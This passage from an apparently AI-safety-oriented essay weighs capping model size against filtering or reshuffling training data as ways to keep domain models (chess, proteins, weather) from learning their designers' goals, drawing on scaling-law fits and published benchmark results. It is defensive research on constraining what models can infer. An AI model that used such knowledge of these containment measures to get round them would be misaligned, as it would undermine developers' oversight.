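N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The original fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Cutting a model to a tenth of its size multiplies the size-dependent term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

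Later papers quote other exponents. *Why Larger Models Learn More* gives 0.46 for α, which would raise the factor to 2.9. That doesn't match the original fit, but it is close to 0.454, the original work's exponent for how the best model size grows with computation. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit changed β considerably, to 0.37, but α only to 0.35. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also arrived at 0.35 for α, using a different collection of text. With the original fit or either of these two, a tenfold cut in model size multiplies the size-dependent loss by 2.2 or 2.3.

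With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, a small model trained on unlimited data could match an efficiently trained model about seven times its size, rather than four times. Longer training could therefore use up more of the safety margin below the onset size.

A larger size-dependent term may raise the total loss only slightly. In the same fit, with unlimited data, a model with a billion parameters has a loss of about 2.17 and one with 100 million has about 2.61, or 20 percent more. But the loss is an average over all text, so it can hide the complete absence of a rare skill.

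These exponents describe general text, and a fit from a single domain would be a better guide for a domain predictor. The closest is in Neumann and Gros (2022), *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained networks with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength grew in proportion to N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. If two Connect Four players differ only in size, the smaller one's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

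E = 1/(1 + (N_large/N_small)^0.88)

With a tenth of the parameters, it would score about 12 percent, a gap of about 350 points on chess's Elo rating scale.

This exponent describes playing strength, so it can't simply replace α in the formula for loss. Neumann and Gros found that a network's loss on positions labelled by a game-solving program poorly predicted how its strength grew with size. They also found that strength stopped growing with size once networks played Connect Four almost perfectly, so a limit set at that size wouldn't reduce playing strength.

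### Measured costs in chess, proteins and weather

In richer domains, how much a size limit reduces ability depends heavily on which ability researchers measure. The chess results below come from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), and the protein results come from *HyPLM Technical Report* (Lin, Zhou and Zhou, 2026).

| Ability | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's chess moves | 55.4% (5 million parameters) | 57.1% (79 million) |
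| Solving chess puzzles | 86.2% (9 million) | 94.2% (270 million) |
| Loss when predicting hidden amino acids | 1.72 (600 million) | 1.41 (6 billion) |
| Correlation with measured effects of mutations | 0.406 (600 million) | 0.409 (6 billion) |

A chess model with a sixteenth of the parameters is less than two percentage points worse at predicting people's moves, and one with 23 million parameters predicts 56.6 percent of them. Design makes a bigger difference, since the older Maia-2 also has 23 million parameters but predicts only 52.0 percent of the same moves. Part of that gap comes from the input, because the newer models are given the seven previous positions as well as the current one.

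People's moves are partly unpredictable, however, which limits how much any model can outperform another. Puzzles have a right answer, so they show more clearly how much ability a small model loses. The puzzle solvers in the table come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), and Monroe and colleagues retested them alongside their own models. The smallest fails on 13.8 percent of puzzles and the largest on 5.8 percent. In matches, the smallest is about 255 Elo points weaker than the largest, or roughly 170 points for each tenfold cut in size, which is half the loss in Connect Four.

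A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in the sequences of natural proteins. A model ten times larger is clearly better at this, as the third row of the table shows. But biologists often want such a model for other tasks, such as predicting which mutations will damage a protein. Across 217 sets of laboratory measurements, the larger model was no better at predicting this. In another family of models, ESM-2, the version with 3 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 650 million.

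*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a mid-sized protein language model can predict the effects of mutations better than a much smaller or larger one. These models score a mutation by comparing the probabilities they assign to the mutated and natural proteins. For the protein PTEN, the smallest ESM-2 model, with 8 million parameters, gave similar probabilities to almost every variant, so nearly all mutations looked harmless. The largest, with 15 billion, assigned a probability close to 1 to the natural amino acid at nearly every position, so nearly all mutations looked harmful. Both models' predictions had correlations below 0.3 with the measured effects on cell growth, while a model with 150 million parameters reached 0.55.

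A model can still be too small to be useful. Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025), in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, used protein language models' activations to predict properties of proteins. The two smallest ESM-2 models, with 8 and 35 million parameters, did worse than the larger ones even with more than 10,000 measurements to learn from. When the researchers fine-tuned the models instead, the gains from size levelled off at around 650 million parameters. Results on other biological tasks also level off, but for different reasons. *ProteomeLM*, which models all the proteins of an organism together, improved up to 112 million parameters but not at 328 million, apparently because its training data ran out. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* found no systematic benefit from size in predicting whether antibodies would make practical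 drugs.

Weather forecasting gives less reason to think small models are enough. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five model designs trained to forecast the atmosphere six hours ahead. With the amount of data fixed, every design's loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters. One design, Pangu, gained little from extra parameters until the researchers doubled its data. For a fixed amount of computation, training on more data helped more than enlarging the model. The benefit of size differed between variables such as wind and temperature.

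Among weather models with about the same number of parameters, wide networks with few layers did better than narrow networks with many, and two of the designs worked well with a single layer. A limit on width would therefore reduce ability substantially in this domain, while a limit on depth might reduce it very little. As in chess, though, it is unclear whether a limit on depth would prevent a model from representing a designer's goal.

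### Small networks with a narrow job

A small network can also beat a large one if developers train it for the specific job they need. Lin, Zhou and Zhou's protein model, HyPLM-Flash, has 652 million parameters. It beat all 28 other models they tested, including one with 15 billion parameters, at predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the chain folds. The researchers had added a short final stage of training on 1.6 million known or predicted protein structures, which taught the model about shape directly. HyPLM-Flash did not have a similar lead in predicting the effects of mutations.

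The best-known recent case involves the ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described a network with 7 million parameters that solved 45 percent of the puzzles in the first ARC test and 8 percent in the harder second one, better than many language models thousands of times larger. Large general models have since scored far higher on both tests, but the network's results remain strong for its size.

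That network applies the same few layers repeatedly to improve its answer, so it can carry out a long computation with few parameters, and its parameter count understates what it can do. The puzzles are also close to the case that a size limit is supposed to prevent. A person invented each rule, and the solver has to infer it from examples, much as a chess model would infer the coach's motif from the earlier puzzles on a sheet. A rule for colouring grids is not a purpose, and the solver doesn't need to know why someone chose it. But the result makes it hard to argue that a few million parameters are too few to infer what a designer had in mind for a particular task.

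### The range of sizes where a limit helps

A small model leaves out whatever does little to improve its predictions. Its developer wants it to leave out the task designer's goal and keep knowledge of the domain, but a size limit that excludes a rarely useful goal also excludes rarely useful chess knowledge, such as how to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight. In chemistry, it might exclude the behaviour of an unusual class of compounds, even if that behaviour is why someone wanted the model.

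How well a network learns something can depend more on how often it appears in training than on how important it is. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that their Connect Four networks made the smallest errors on the most frequent positions, although these come early in the game and take a conventional solving program the longest to work out. In checkers and the African board game Oware, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Certain late positions come up unusually often in those games, though they have little effect on the result. The largest networks evaluated these positions better than medium-sized ones did, but evaluated the more important early positions worse.

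A size limit therefore helps only if some sizes are large enough to learn the domain but too small to learn the goal. In the earlier chess example, the i-th domain feature has utility 1/i². Removing 90 percent of the domain error takes six features, so a suitable size exists only if the goal's utility is lower than the sixth feature's, which is 1/36, or about 0.028. Removing 99 percent takes 61 features, and the goal's utility then has to be lower than about 0.00027. So if the developer tolerates a tenth as much error, the goal has to be about a hundred times less useful for the limit to work.

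The requirement is stricter in domains where loss falls slowly with size. If loss falls as it does for text, with α at 0.34, halving the size-dependent loss takes a model 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as large. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, models learn skills in order of use, and the usefulness of the last skill learned is proportional to N^−(1+α). The larger model's last skill is therefore 7.7^1.34, or about 15, times less useful than the smaller one's. Each time the developer halves the tolerated error, a goal has to be about 15 times less useful to stay out of the model. In the chess example, where utilities fall faster, it has to be only about 4 times less useful.

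In some domains, ability levels off as models grow, as it does near perfect play in Connect Four and in predicting the effects of mutations. A developer can stop increasing model size at that point without losing ability, and so has no reason to go further. The model might already represent the task designers' goals by then.

Developers can also widen the range by showing the model rare parts of the domain more often. According to Neumann and Gros, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compared choosing training positions by how often they occur in people's games with giving every distinct position the same weight. Equal weighting led to better puzzle solving. Equal weighting makes rare chess knowledge more useful, so a model of a given size should learn more of it before it learns the goal. This works only if the rare positions don't also carry more traces of the goal.

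No model size is both large enough to do well in the domain and too small to represent the designers' goal if that goal shows in nearly every task, or if the model can't do well without it. A size limit may then reduce ability without making the model any safer. For example, the smaller of Karvonen's two chess models won far fewer games than the larger one, yet a probe could read the players' skill from it almost as well.

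### Lowering the goal's utility through the data

A size limit takes away the room a model needs to represent the task designers' goal, but representing that goal would still improve its predictions as much as before. Developers could instead change the data so that representing the goal helps less, which would let them use a larger model.

In the chess example, removing the motif's traces from 99 percent of puzzles raises the goal's critical width from 5 to 50. A model just too narrow to learn the goal is then left with 1 percent of the domain error instead of 13 percent, so a size limit sacrifices much less ability. But imperfect cleaning may not be enough by itself, since any model wider than 50 would still learn the goal from the puzzles the developer missed.

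One way to clean the data is to take tasks from a mechanical source. A program could replace the coach's sheets by drawing positions at random from a large collection of games and keeping those with a single winning move. The program's rule reflects somebody's purpose, but it never changes, so a model gains nothing by tracking it as a variable. Weather models already learn from data of this kind, because no one decides what the atmosphere will do next. Protein data are partly similar. About 80 percent of the training data for HyPLM-Flash came from archives and from environmental samples, in which researchers sequence whatever organisms are present. The model still matched others of its size at predicting the effects of mutations.

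The disadvantage is that random positions would contain fewer examples of the rare but instructive tactics a good coach would select, so the model might need many more puzzles to learn them. The developer could compensate by having the program sample each tactic equally often, in random order.

Randomizing the order sacrifices even less ability, because it keeps every puzzle. It hides the motif of the week from a model of any size, provided the developer mixes individual puzzles across sheets. Shuffling whole sheets would not be enough, since the puzzles within each sheet would still share a motif.

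Whether this reduces ability depends on how much the order matters in the domain. The solution to a chess puzzle doesn't depend on the previous puzzle, so a solver shouldn't need to know the order. But Monroe and colleagues found that their models predicted people's moves substantially more accurately when given up to seven earlier positions, and they suggest that past moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. A developer who removed that history to hide people's intentions would also make the model worse at predicting their moves.

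Coaches often order puzzles from easy to hard, which may also help with learning. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found in experiments on an artificial task that networks sometimes needed broad data to learn a narrow skill. This happened when the skill was built from simpler ones, which the broad data taught first. A developer who strips a dataset down to the target skill, or removes easy exercises because they look like teaching, may therefore make the skill much slower to learn. Michaud and colleagues also studied the alternative of cutting a narrow model out of a general one by deleting the parts it doesn't need. Skills were often not confined to separate parts of the network, so a cut can damage skills the developer wants to keep or leave behind some they want to remove.

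Developers can also filter material that reveals a purpose out of the training data. The strongest evidence that filtering works comes from a different problem, keeping knowledge of biological threats out of language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to these threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering can therefore keep specific knowledge out of a model large enough to hold it, and may withstand fine-tuning better than a size limit would.

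But the filtered models could still use the dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. This weakness would matter even more for a designer's goal, since a model would normally infer the current goal from its input rather than recall it from training. A filter would have to remove the examples that teach a model to infer goals, as well as any statements about what the coach wants.

Those examples are also harder to find than text about pathogens, which a classifier can recognize by its subject. Fork week can be detected only from which puzzles appear together, so a filter that judges each puzzle separately would let them all through.

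A developer could check whether traces of the coach's plan remain in the data by training a separate model to predict the next puzzle's motif, once with the earlier puzzles in their real order and once with unrelated puzzles in their place. If the real order gives better predictions, traces remain. This test model should be larger than the intended model, so it can detect traces too weak for the smaller model to learn. It should predict motifs rather than solutions, because a large model might solve the puzzles by calculation and show no benefit from a pattern that a weaker model would rely on.
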